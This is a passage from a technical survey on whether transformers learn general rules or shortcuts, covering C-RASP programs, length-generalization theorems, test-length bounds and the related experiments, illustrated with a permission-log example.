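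The formula also indicates how long inputs must be for the guarantee to apply. For a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the exponent is about 59. N⁵⁹ is more than the total number of N-bit strings until N reaches about 535, so the guarantee cannot apply to shorter inputs and may start only at much greater lengths. In the permission log, where each line reads "granted" or "withdrawn", only the latest line counts, so the task has the same sensitivity profile as FIRST. A log of a hundred lines is therefore too short for the theorem to give any reason to expect errors.

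### Simulating a step-by-step machine in a few layers

An automaton reads symbols one at a time, using a fixed table to look up its next state from its current state and the symbol. A network could copy this procedure with one layer per symbol, but *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* proves that far fewer layers are enough. The paper calls an exact simulation a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the number of symbols, so a shortcut in this sense can be right on every input.

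Combining updates in pairs, as with the rearranged objects, gives every automaton a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Many automata need no extra depth at all for longer inputs, because they can be built from two kinds of part:

- A counter tracks a total up to a remainder, like the switch that somebody keeps pressing. Attention averages over the whole log, and the feed-forward network converts the count into a remainder.
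- A memory holds the most recent setting, like the lines that read "granted" or "withdrawn". Attention looks up the latest one.

One layer can simulate either part. The number of layers needed to link the parts depends on how many states the automaton has, but not on the length of the input. Unless TC0 equals NC1, there are exceptions for which the number of layers must grow with the length of the input, including automata that can rearrange five objects in every possible way.

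Training often finds such solutions. The paper trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. One of the tasks involved five objects, so the failure in *The Lagrangian Brain* is not inevitable. Training used at most a million of at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, so the models could not have simply memorized whole strings. However, training was unstable, and the best run's accuracy is a poor guide to that of a typical run.

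These models also received the correct state as a label after every symbol, which real training data rarely provide. Without many of these labels, transformers sometimes failed to find a good solution to the five-object task. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a stored state, still succeeded. The labels may explain why these transformers learned PARITY on 100-symbol strings while those of Kövér and colleagues, which received one label per string, did not.

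These models were trained on PARITY using strings in which each symbol was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and their accuracy fell as the share of 1s in the test strings moved away from half. The recurrent network's accuracy remained perfect. Counting is exact only if the feed-forward network has learned the right remainder for every count, and random strings provide almost no examples of extreme counts. A partly learned version of an exact method can therefore be a shortcut solution.

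### Two faulty models with the same score

A small automaton shows how this can mislead a tester. Suppose a permission starts inactive, and the log contains three kinds of line. A "press" switches the permission between active and inactive, a "reset" makes it inactive, and any other line leaves it unchanged.

| Current state | After a press | After a reset | After another line |
|---|---|---|---|
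| Inactive | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Active | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

The permission is active if the number of presses since the latest reset is odd. An exact solution therefore needs both a counter and a memory.

A hypothetical model A has learned only the counter, so it counts all the presses in the log and ignores resets. On the log "press, press, press, reset, press, press", the permission goes active, inactive, active, inactive, active, inactive. Model A counts five presses, an odd number, and wrongly answers that the permission is active. It is wrong exactly when an odd number of presses comes before the latest reset.

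Model B handles resets correctly but was trained on few examples with many presses. If there have been 16 or more presses since the latest reset, or since the start of a log without resets, it always answers "active", which is wrong when the number of those presses is even.

Model A is wrong on 0.47% of random 20-line logs and model B on 0.48%, if each line is a press with probability 1/2 and a reset with probability 1/2,000. In a test of 1,000 such logs, each model would make about five errors and score roughly 99.5%, which would give no reason to choose between them.

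The two models could perform very differently in use. If a company resets the permission every evening, model A will be wrong on about half of the logs that cover more than a day, while model B will be right as long as there are few presses between resets. If another company never uses resets but presses the switch dozens of times, model A will be right every time and model B will be wrong on about half the logs. A tester could expose either fault with a handful of chosen logs, but only if they thought to test resets or long runs of presses.

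Real models also reach similar scores by different procedures. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on lists of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, then examined the models' internal vectors. Some models combined the rearrangements in ever longer blocks. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which halves the number of possible final orders. They then chose among the remaining orders with a similar but more brittle block method.

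Two training runs that differed only in the order of the examples could produce different procedures. Both kinds of model were accurate on new lists up to about the training length. Beyond that, the models that used only blocks generally stayed accurate up to greater lengths than the others. A test limited to the training lengths would not have shown which procedure a model had learned.

Changing the size of the numbers in a task can cause errors, just as changing the length of a list can. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026) gave transformers several points on a straight line and had them predict its value at another point. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, solves this exactly. When the line's coefficients lay between −1 and 1, as in training, the transformer's mean squared error was 0.000009.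 It rose to 4.29 when they ranged from −5 to 5, and to 27 when they ranged from −10 to 10. The error also grew relative to the size of the answers.

This failure has more than one cause. The final layer normalization limits what the model can represent. It keeps the outputs within a fixed range, so no setting of the parameters could give the right answer for arbitrarily large values. But removing this limit did not make training find least squares. When Naim and colleagues trained a model without the final normalization, it also did very well on the training range and badly outside it.

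### Whether larger models learn more general procedures

Larger models might lose such faults by moving from memorized cases to general procedures. Transformers can learn general procedures, such as the block method that Li and colleagues found, and memorizing strings could not have produced the results on the 19 automata. Pretraining also seems to help in some cases. Pretrained Pythia language models tended to learn the more robust procedure, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the less robust one. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, with or without pretraining.

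The evidence that model size itself causes the shift is weaker. Li and colleagues found that size had little effect on which procedure a model learned. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that running a network's layers repeatedly substantially improved state tracking on longer inputs, while making ordinary transformers larger did not bring comparable gains.

More data may not easily fix this either. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) found in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* that as the number of states and the input length increase, the amount of training data needed for state tracking grows much faster for transformers than for recurrent networks. Training transformers on one length did little to improve their performance on another, and sometimes hurt it, so they seem to learn a separate solution for each length.

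Li and colleagues describe their models as small-scale, so a shift could still happen at sizes they did not test. To detect it, researchers would have to compare small and large models on inputs where a general rule and a shortcut give different answers, because either solution can score above 99% on ordinary inputs.

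## When does a rule learned on short inputs hold on longer ones?

The two procedures that Li and colleagues found in their models performed equally well up to about the training length and differed in accuracy only on longer inputs. Length generalization, or correctness on inputs longer than any seen in training, can therefore distinguish a general rule from a shortcut. It also matters in practice because a company's log keeps growing after the developers finish testing.

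Early results looked inconsistent. In 2020, Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on regular languages, the languages that finite automata recognize. The models handled longer strings in some languages but not in others that looked just as simple, while recurrent networks did well on all of them. Other researchers found that transformers trained to copy short strings could copy longer ones when no symbol appeared twice, but often failed when parts of the string repeated. Circuit classes don't explain the difference, since all of these tasks are in TC0.

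In 2024, Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that a simple RASP-L program can solve. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, a small programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer's layers. It tightly limits what a program may do with positions. If training favours simple procedures, and the simplest one that fits the short inputs also works at every length, the model can handle longer inputs without further learning.

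Experiments supported the conjecture, but Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, pointed out two gaps. Nobody had proved a link between RASP-L programs and generalization. RASP-L also lacked a complete formal definition, so when nobody had found a program for a task, nobody could prove that none existed.

### A programming language based on counting

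Huang and colleagues addressed both gaps with C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang had recently introduced. Each line of a C-RASP program computes a value at every position of the input, using only that position and earlier ones. It can check the symbol at that position, count the earlier positions where a condition holds, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine conditions with AND, OR and NOT. The program's answer is the value of its last line at the final position.

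This program accepts balanced parentheses nested at most four deep:

1. opens(i) = the number of positions up to i that hold "("
2. closes(i) = the number of positions up to i that hold ")"
3. fault(i) is true if closes(i) > opens(i) or opens(i) > closes(i) + 4
4. faults(i) = the number of positions up to i at which line 3 is true
5. accept(i) is true if faults(i) = 0 and opens(i) = closes(i)

Line 3 catches a parenthesis that closes nothing and nesting that goes too deep. Line 4 is necessary because a later symbol can hide an earlier fault, as in the string (()))(, which has three parentheses of each kind but is not balanced:

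| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ( | ) | ) | ) | ( |
| opens | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| closes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| fault | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| faults | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A transformer can follow the program closely. An attention head that weights all earlier positions equally computes the fraction of them that hold "(". A feed-forward network then compares the fractions for line 3, and the next layer counts the faults in the same way. No line of the program depends on the length of the string, so the same weights work for every length.

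Huang and colleagues idealize the feed-forward network by giving it an exact step function, which can detect any difference, however small. Two counts that differ by 1 give shares that differ by only 1/i at position i. Real networks only approximate a step function, so they may miss that difference at position 50,000.

### Why PARITY has no program

In a string of all 1s, a condition that involves no counting has the same value at every position, because it depends only on the current symbol. A count of such a condition either rises by 1 at each position or stays at 0. Sums of these counts therefore change linearly, and two straight lines cross at most once, so the result of comparing two sums stops changing beyond some length. Any condition that uses this result also stops changing, so its count eventually either rises by 1 at each position or stays constant, and the same argument applies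 to each later step of the program. The correct answer to PARITY keeps changing, because it flips with every additional 1.

Huang and colleagues added two kinds of positional operation to C-RASP. A periodic operation checks, for example, whether a position is odd or even, and a local one looks back a fixed number of places. These operations solve PARITY for strings made up entirely of 1s, where the answer depends on whether the last position is even. They don't help in general, because we can surround every 1 with so many 0s that local operations reach no other 1, and choose the spacing so that every 1 falls at the same point of every period. The positional operations then give the same result at each 1, so the program must again rely on its counts.

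Kozachinskiy and colleagues showed with a four-layer construction that a transformer can represent PARITY, but no C-RASP program computes it.

### Finding the latest setting has no program either

C-RASP's limits are more surprising for the permission log in which administrators write "granted" or "withdrawn". If every line is one or the other, a program only has to read the last line. But Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program, even with the positional operations, can determine whether the latest change was a grant if any number of unrelated lines can follow it.

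Their proof assumes that such a program exists and extends it. At each "granted" line, the extended program looks one line back to check whether the latest earlier change was also a grant. By counting these cases, it can tell whether the log contains two grants with no withdrawal between them. A 2008 result by Andreas Krebs on a related logic implies that C-RASP cannot do this.

Counting fails here. When the program reaches a "granted" line, it can't yet determine whether a withdrawal will follow. At the end of the log it has the total numbers of grants and withdrawals, but these don't show which came last. A program can, however, find the first change in the log by checking that the number of earlier changes is zero.

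A transformer can represent the lookup for logs up to any fixed length, for example by giving later positions higher attention scores. But later positions must score higher across the whole log, and training on short logs doesn't determine the scores for distances that never occurred in them.

### The theorem of Huang and colleagues

The theorem concerns an idealized learner. For each context length n, the learner knows the right output for every input of up to n/2 tokens. It considers all transformers of context length n that reproduce these outputs exactly, and picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The complexity measure adds up:

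- the number of layers and attention heads
- the number of bits of precision
- the size of the weights, and the rank of the matrices that produce attention values, which limits how much independent information a head can pass on
- the strength of any attention that depends on positions alone, summed over all distances

The last item penalizes accidental attention between positions too far apart to have appeared together in training. Ordinary training has no such penalty, but Huang and colleagues argue that random starting weights have a similar effect in wide networks, where the unwanted attention scores start close to zero. The measure leaves out vector width because a network with a separate learned vector for each position may need more width to tell more positions apart.

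A transformer with a context of 1,000 tokens and one with a context of 2,000 have different numbers of position vectors, so it isn't obvious what it means for them to carry out the same procedure. Huang and colleagues therefore defined the Limit Transformer, a mathematical model that is never trained. It has unlimited context and finite-precision parameters. Its attention score between positions i and j is the usual product of query and key plus a term φ(j, i), which can be any function of the two positions.

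The theorem requires a Limit Transformer that is periodic and local. Periodic means that the position vectors repeat after a fixed number of positions. Local means that φ depends only on the distance between two positions and is zero beyond some fixed distance. For any function f, these two statements are then equivalent:

1. Some periodic and local Limit Transformer computes f at every length.
2. The complexity of the learner's choices stays bounded, and there is a length N₀ beyond which every transformer it picks is right on all inputs that fit into its context.

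The proof that the first statement implies the second works by elimination. If a suitable Limit Transformer exists, it yields a correct transformer for every context length, and the complexity of all these transformers stays below one fixed bound. The learner therefore never has to go more than slightly above that bound. Finite precision and the penalty on distant attention leave only finitely many procedures under the bound. Each wrong one makes a mistake on some input, and the learner discards it once n/2 reaches the length of that input, so for large enough n only correct procedures remain.

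Every C-RASP program with periodic and local operations translates into a suitable Limit Transformer, so the guarantee applies to any function that has such a program. It is an open question whether some functions have a suitable Limit Transformer but no such program.

The theorem is weaker for functions that have no suitable Limit Transformer. Huang and colleagues proved only that the learner keeps failing on these functions if the test lengths grow fast enough compared with the training lengths, so it might still generalize from n/2 to n on some of them.

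They also found a direct way to show that some tasks have no suitable Limit Transformer. When such a transformer processes 2N tokens, everything it computes in the second half can depend on only a constant times log N bits of information from the first half. Copying an arbitrary string of N bits requires all N bits, so no Limit Transformer can do it. The same is true of addition, because adding zero to a number means copying it.

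The theorem's assumptions limit what it implies about real models. It assumes that the learner trains on every input up to half its context length, which means about two quadrillion strings for binary inputs of up to 50 symbols, and that it always finds a nearly simplest solution. In practice, gradient descent uses a small sample and may get stuck before reaching such a solution. The theorem covers models with a learned vector for each position and models with no position vectors, but not models with rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position and are common in recent language models. It guarantees success only beyond N₀ and gives no value for N₀, so a developer can't use it to work out how long the training or test inputs have to be.

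### How well the predictions held

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on eight algorithmic tasks with inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths up to 150. A string counted as correct only if every step of the output was right. The theory makes these predictions:

| Task | Program with positional operations? | Program without them? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of two symbols | Yes | Yes |
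| Most frequent of 26 letters | Yes | Yes |
| Sorting distinct numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Three interleaved majorities | Yes | None found |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | Yes | No |
| Copying, repeated symbols | No | No |
| PARITY | No | No |
| Binary addition | No | No |

The results agreed with the table. Transformers with position vectors generalized on the first five tasks and failed on the last three, while those without position vectors matched the right-hand column. Addition is weaker evidence than the other tasks, because no ordinary configuration learned it perfectly even at the training lengths.

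The other test used the 17 regular languages from the 2020 study by Bhattamishra and colleagues. Huang and colleagues found programs for 13 of them and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalized only on the 13. The task of finding the latest setting is one of the other four. Older measures of complexity predicted these results much less well. For example, one standard hierarchy places parentheses nested up to 12 deep at level 12 and the latest-setting task at level 2, but the transformers generalized only on the parentheses.

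For each task, Huang and colleagues chose the network size and learning rate that worked best on lengths from 51 to 100. A developer without long examples can't make that choice. The selection makes the failures more convincing, because even the best settings did not prevent them. The successes show that training can find a general solution, but not that a typical run will. For example, Altabaa and colleagues' models generalized poorly on parentheses nested at most four deep, although the five-line program above solves that task.

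### An algorithm that sorts the languages

To apply the theory to a new task, Huang and colleagues had to find a program or prove that there was none. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides, for any regular language, whether a C-RASP program without positional operations exists.

They illustrate the need for it with two languages whose automata look much alike. One contains the strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, and the other contains the strings built from ab and aabb. To see how the languages differ, let the height at a position be the number of a's so far minus the number of b's.

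Counting is enough to recognize strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa. The height must stay between −2 and 1 and end at 0. Each bbaa block takes the height through −1, −2, −1 and 0. So whenever the height is 0, it must have been at −1 exactly twice as often as at −2. A forbidden piece such as ba or bbabaa breaks this ratio, and the program can record the fault as the parentheses program does.

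The same idea fails for strings built from ab and aabb. The string aabbaabb is valid and abaababb is not, but both visit height 0 twice, height 1 four times and height 2 twice. The ab at the start of the invalid string never reaches height 2, which offsets the extra visit to height 2 later. Yang and colleagues' algorithm shows that no other combination of counts works either. In their experiment, transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalized to length 150 on the first language but not on this one.

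C-RASP cannot express the remainder counters or the latest-setting memories that let a transformer simulate many automata in a few layers. Yang and colleagues therefore used counters that can grow without limit. Their algorithm adds these counters one at a time until they account for all of an automaton's behaviour or no further counter helps. A C-RASP program exists in the first case but not in the second. The regular languages with C-RASP programs are exactly those that can be built from balanced parentheses of bounded depth.

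Yang and colleagues then tested transformers on 125 regular languages. They trained the models on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The task was to report the automaton's state after each symbol. The models had no position vectors, and a separator after each symbol prevented them from reading the latest symbol directly from the position where they had to answer. Accuracy stayed near perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages with a C-RASP program, but collapsed on the others, typically soon after length 50. The pattern held with ten times as much training data on the 100 languages where they tried it, and on 50 more complicated languages with training lengths of up to 200.

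This set-up also favoured success. Yang and colleagues selected settings by accuracy on the longest test strings, and tried up to 1,000 random starting points per language until five runs had mastered the training lengths. Their results disagree with those of Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell, who argued in 2025 that transformers consistently fail outside a much smaller class of languages. Yang and colleagues note that Li and Cotterell tested only three languages between that smaller class and the limits of C-RASP, and had models classify whole strings instead of predicting each step. The second difference suggests that, even when a solution exists, whether a model learns it can depend on the form of the training signal.

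### Whether pretraining removes the failures

These networks were small, with at most 12 layers, and each learned a single task from scratch. Large language models might have learned better procedures from the large amount of varied text they are trained on. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Born a Transformer* by studying copying and retrieval.

In a retrieval task, the model sees a string and a query symbol and must name a neighbour of that symbol. If the string is "k 4 m 4 t" and the query is 4, the symbol to the right of the first 4 is m, and the one to the right of the last 4 is t. C-RASP programs can retrieve a neighbour when the query occurs only once, or a neighbour of its first occurrence when it occurs several times. They can't do this for its last occurrence, which is the latest-setting task again. They can also copy strings without repeated symbols, but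 not strings with them. In theory, retrieving the left neighbour is as easy as retrieving the right one, and copying backwards is as easy as copying forwards.

Veitsman and colleagues first prompted Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to do these tasks on strings of 10 to 50 symbols. The results departed from the theory. Every model was better at retrieving to the right than to the left, and at copying forwards than backwards. The models copied forwards almost perfectly even when symbols repeated, although no program exists for that task, and did poorly at retrieving from the first occurrence, for which a program does exist. The copying result doesn't contradict the theory, because 50 symbols is not long for a model trained on whole documents.

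The preference for one direction seems to come from pretraining. Many language models contain induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Models use this skill constantly when predicting ordinary text. Copying what came before the earlier occurrence requires "anti-induction heads", which were weaker in the pretrained models. When Veitsman and colleagues disabled the induction heads, forward copying got much worse while backward copying hardly changed. Disabling the anti-induction heads had the opposite effect.

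They then fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) on strings of up to 100 symbols and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. The difference between left and right largely disappeared. The model was perfect on every task that has a C-RASP program and lost accuracy on every task that has none. Fine-tuning therefore repaired a weakness that came from pretraining but didn't remove the failures that the theory predicts. This is direct evidence that pretraining doesn't remove the limit, but it comes from one model, which is small by 2026 standards. None of these papers reports fine-tuning a larger model to see whether the same division appears.

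Two further tests used more realistic material. In one, the models copied paragraphs of about 500 tokens of scrambled Lorem ipsum, a meaningless Latin filler text. The same prompts had produced perfect copies of passages from recent research papers. Nearly every error in copying the scrambled text began at an ambiguous token, one that appeared in several places with different tokens after it. Sometimes the model then inserted a long stretch from another part of the paragraph.

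Almost all errors began at ambiguous tokens. Chance would not explain this, since ambiguous tokens made up only 32 of the 72 distinct tokens in an average paragraph for the Llama models. We would expect this pattern from a model that copies by looking up the current token, because an ambiguous token gives the lookup several candidates. The test doesn't show how often copying goes wrong, because Veitsman and colleagues examined where errors started and left out outputs whose length was far from the original's.

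The other test used histories of 10 to 25 changes to a software project, each change with a random identifier. The models had to list the changes either in the given order, as a programmer would to undo them, or in reverse, as a programmer would to apply them to another version. The Llama models were almost perfect in the given order and worse in reverse, while the Qwen models could not do the task at all. Mistakes in the reverse order could damage real software. But the theory predicts no difference between the two directions, so the gap comes from what the models had learned and is not evidence for the limits of C-RASP.

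Veitsman and colleagues also trained small models with rotary encodings. The results mostly matched the predictions, although the theorem does not cover such models. The exception was copying without repeated symbols, where models trained directly on the task did not generalize perfectly even though a program for it exists. Models trained to retrieve a single neighbour generalized perfectly, and applying them repeatedly gave correct copies.

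### Applying the theory to a permission log

The lack of a program therefore predicts failure on longer inputs more reliably than the existence of one predicts success. The theorem guarantees success when a program exists, but real training sometimes falls short of that guarantee. There is no proof that ordinary training must fail when no program exists, but in these experiments models trained or fine-tuned on such tasks consistently did worse on longer inputs.

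For the permission log, we can work out the predictions from the definition of C-RASP:

| What the log records | What the agent must work out | C-RASP program? |
|---|---|---|
| Only "granted" and "withdrawn" | The last line | Yes |
| The same, with any number of unrelated lines | The latest change | No |
| Presses of a switch | Whether their number is odd | No |
| Suspensions that each need a release | Whether the two totals are equal | Yes |
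| Exchanges of roles between accounts | Who holds which role | No |

The ranking from circuit theory is different. There, the hard case is the exchange of roles among five or more accounts. For length generalization, two accounts are enough to make the task hard, because tracking swaps between them is PARITY. Nested suspensions need only two counts, though they look complicated. The log with "granted" and "withdrawn", which looks easiest, becomes unsafe once unrelated lines can accumulate after the latest change.

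The table also suggests a remedy. If the software repeats the current status at least once every 20 lines, a program with local operations can find it by looking back 20 places, which puts the second log in the safe group. The theory then gives a reason to expect generalization, but the company would still have to test whether its model had learned the lookup.

These predictions require an exact description of the task, which a request in ordinary language seldom provides, and Yang and colleagues' algorithm covers only regular languages and programs without positional operations. The predictions apply only to answers that a model gives without first writing out intermediate steps. For a pretrained model, people outside the developer may not know how long the training inputs were, so "fails on longer inputs" could mean at 200 lines or at 200,000. Testers also can't use the theory to predict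 which long inputs a model will get wrong, or how many, but they can use it to choose where to look for failures, namely in logs where thousands of unrelated lines follow the latest withdrawal.

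## How long must test inputs be to guarantee correctness?

Huang and colleagues proved that their idealized learner succeeds beyond some length N₀, but they did not show how to calculate N₀. Testers need a similar threshold for the length of their inputs. Suppose a tester has the correct rule as a short program and assumes that the model also behaves like a short, possibly wrong, program. If the two programs differ, there is a shortest string on which they disagree. Even testing every shorter string would not reveal the fault.

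Length complexity is the worst case of this shortest length. For programs of size at most c, it is

f(c) = max over P and Q of min { length of w : P and Q disagree on w },

where P and Q range over all pairs of programs of size at most c that compute different functions. A tester who checks every string up to length f(c) either finds an error or has a proof that the model is correct. Stopping any earlier leaves at least one pair of programs that the tests can't tell apart. For a learner, f(c) is the length at which the training data always leave only one candidate function. Both guarantees require knowing c.

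### Programs for which a bound exists

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, calculated bounds for several classes of program, the simplest being finite automata. Two automata with at most n states each either agree on every string or disagree on one of length at most 2n − 2. To see why, combine the states of both automata and group those that accept the same continuations of up to k symbols. At k = 0 there are two groups, the accepting and the rejecting states. If raising k by one splits no group, no group will ever split again. Since 2n states allow at most 2n − 2 splits, the splitting ends by k = 2n − 2.

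An automaton needs only two states to track the permission log with presses, resets and other lines. If a tester knew that a model behaved like a two-state automaton, testing it on the 13 logs of at most two lines would be enough to prove it correct. The hypothetical model A, which ignores resets, fails on the log "press, reset". But model B, which loses track at 16 presses, is equivalent to a 16-state automaton and is correct on every log of up to 15 lines. The bound for 16 states is 30 lines, and there are about 300 trillion logs of up to that length. The tester can't determine from the test results how many states to allow for.

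Chen and colleagues also proved that a class has a computable bound exactly when some algorithm can decide whether two of its programs compute the same function. Given a bound, an algorithm can decide this by running both programs on every string up to that length. Conversely, given such an algorithm, we can compute a bound by listing all pairs of programs of size at most c, discarding the equivalent pairs, and testing each remaining pair on longer and longer strings until its programs disagree. Context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as the syntax of programming languages, have no computable bound, because no algorithm can decide whether two of them generate the same strings.

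Chen and colleagues found a bound on input length for one-layer programs in C-RASP, the counting language. The bound is proportional to T², where T is the largest constant in the program. For a restricted kind of two-layer program, their bound is T raised to a power that grows with the number of attention heads.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, studied Limit Transformers of one and two layers and required the outputs of two networks to agree only to within an amount of order ε. Their proofs replace a long string with a short one that has nearly the same effect on both networks. If the networks agree on all short strings, they must therefore nearly agree on the long one.

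In the one-layer case, the networks multiply attention scores by ln n and round weights below 2^(−p) to zero. A token whose score is γ below the highest has a relative weight of n^(−γ), which rounds to zero once n passes 2^(p/γ). Beyond that length, attention averages equally over the highest-scoring tokens, so the output depends on the proportions of different tokens, which a short string can reproduce. With 16 bits of precision, this length is 65,536 tokens for a gap of 1 and about 4.3 billion for a gap of 0.5.

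The bound also has a term proportional to the sixth power of the vocabulary size, divided by ε². The sixth power is 729 for a log with three kinds of line, but about 10²⁸ for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so the formula gives no usable test length for a language model.

Izzo and colleagues also proved a version for average error, which requires long and short strings to contain each token in similar proportions. Some condition like this is necessary because if a kind of log entry appears only in logs longer than those tested, the tests can't show what the model does with it.

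The two-layer result assumes exact arithmetic and gives a length that can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights. In experiments on small trained models, the error levelled off as test strings got longer, and at a lower value when the training strings were longer. The experiments support the general pattern but don't test the numbers the formulas give.

### Why two-layer counting programs have no bound

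These results left open whether C-RASP programs in general have a computable bound. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no such bound exists, even for programs of depth two. A function is computable if some program calculates it and always finishes, so even towers of exponentials are computable. For any computable function proposed as a bound, there are two C-RASP programs that agree on every string within the bound but differ on some longer string.

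The proof turns Diophantine equations into programs. A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with integer coefficients whose solutions must be whole numbers. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method that decides whether any such equation has a solution, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists.

Any Diophantine equation breaks down into steps of the form u = c, u + v = w and u × v = w. A string can represent a number by how often a letter occurs in it, so C-RASP can check the constants and sums directly. Multiplication is harder, because C-RASP can only add, subtract and compare counts. Yang and colleagues solved this by having the string lay out the multiplication as repeated blocks, with capital letters as helpers. For 3 × 2 = 6, the string is

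uuu www v WWW V www v WWW V

(the spaces are only for readability). It has three u's, two v's and six w's. The program checks these conditions:

- All the u's come first.
- v and V alternate, starting with v and ending with V.
- w occurs only while the totals of v and V are equal, and W only while v is one ahead.
- At every v, the total of w minus the total of W equals the total of u.
- At every V, the totals of w and W are equal.

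The helper blocks cancel the earlier w's, so comparing running totals measures only the current block. The program has depth two because each condition compares counts at a position, and a second layer of counting checks that no position violates a condition.

The string lists the steps one after another, separated by markers, and the program checks that each variable has the same count in every step. The program therefore accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution.

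Suppose we had a computable bound. For any equation, we could write the corresponding program and run it on every string up to the bound for its size. If the program accepted none of them, it would be equivalent to a program that rejects everything, so the equation would have no solution. That would be the method Hilbert asked for, so no computable bound can exist.

This also explains why Huang and colleagues could not give a general formula for N₀. It doesn't contradict the earlier bounds. The two-layer programs of Chen and colleagues can't add a constant to a comparison, as in "opens is at most closes plus 4", and Yang and colleagues proved that such programs can't even recognize balanced parentheses nested to a fixed depth. The two-layer networks of Izzo and colleagues respond smoothly to small changes, but testing whether two counts are exactly equal seems to need a sudden jump.

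### An illustration: one digit in a short program

The equation x² − 61y² = 1, which does not come from the paper, illustrates how large the gap between a program's size and the necessary test length can be. Its smallest solution in positive whole numbers is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980.

Consider a C-RASP program for strings in two parts, with different letters in each part. The first part lays out x × x in the way described above, and the second lays out y × y. At the end, the program checks that y is at least 1 and that the count for x² equals 61 times the count for y², plus 1. The whole program takes a few dozen short lines. If we change only the constant 61, the shortest accepted string changes as follows:

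| Constant | Smallest positive solution | Shortest accepted string |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | x = 3, y = 2 | 41 symbols |
| 60 | x = 31, y = 4 | 2,059 symbols |
| 61 | x = 1,766,319,049, y = 226,153,980 | about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ symbols |
| 62 | x = 63, y = 8 | 8,279 symbols |

With the constant 61, every accepted string contains at least x² (about 3.1 × 10¹⁸) copies of one letter, and the helper letters roughly double the length. The program therefore gives the same answer as one that rejects everything on every string shorter than 3 × 10¹⁸ symbols. A computer that reads a billion symbols per second would need about 200 years to read the shortest string on which the two programs differ.

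A tester who had tried the constants 60 and 62 might reasonably expect inputs of a few thousand symbols to be enough for 61. A mathematician would not have to test, because a centuries-old method finds the smallest solution of any equation of this form. That method also gives a bound on input length for this family of programs. The example therefore understates the theorem, which concerns Diophantine equations in general.

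### What limited precision changes

The theorem applies to transformers that store numbers with a fixed number of bits but compute attention sums exactly before rounding. They always round down, so an average of minus one billionth becomes the negative number closest to zero that the format can store, rather than zero itself. The network can therefore detect that one count is smaller than another at any input length. Real hardware rounds while it adds, and is not guaranteed to detect the difference.

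If the attention weights are also rounded, a computable bound exists. Yang and colleagues proved that these fixed-precision transformers are equivalent to C-RASP programs that can count only up to a threshold. The length complexity of both is exponential in their size.

The proof of the upper bound translates "at least c presses" into a chain of c statements that there was a press, before it another press, and so on. A constant c with p binary digits can produce a chain of 2^p links. By a known theorem about this kind of logic, if any string satisfies a formula, then some string of length at most polynomial in the formula's size also satisfies it.

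The bound can't be much lower in the worst case, because a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can accept exactly those strings that contain at least 2^p copies of some symbol. At 16 bits, only strings with at least 65,536 copies distinguish it from a network that rejects everything. At 32 bits, the threshold is about 4.3 billion copies.

Neither idealization fits real models well. Fixed-precision transformers can't compute MAJORITY or recognize parentheses nested to a fixed depth, yet trained transformers have generalized to longer inputs on both tasks. The version with exact attention can do both, but there is no computable bound on how long its test inputs must be to guarantee correctness.

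*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies how the length and number of training strings interact in fixed-precision transformers of any depth. Its theorem gives no guarantee when the training strings are shorter than a threshold length C, however many the learner sees. At length C, the guarantee requires about s^C times as many strings as it does when the strings are very long, where s is the alphabet size. At length s × C, it requires at most twice as many as when they are very long.

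Short random strings may include almost no positive examples. In one test task, the network must say whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared. No string shorter than 15 letters can contain them all, and only about three in a million random strings of 15 letters do, so a thousand such strings would probably include no positive example. At 50 letters, about 60% of random strings contain all 15 letters of the alphabet. In experiments with small transformers and ordinary training, longer strings often greatly reduced the number of examples the models needed.

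Henry and colleagues also proved a result about approximate agreement, which suits testers better than exact agreement because they can estimate it by sampling. If two fixed-precision transformers disagree on at most a fraction ε of random strings up to a sufficient length (roughly s × C for moderate ε), they disagree on less than 3ε of random strings at any greater maximum length.

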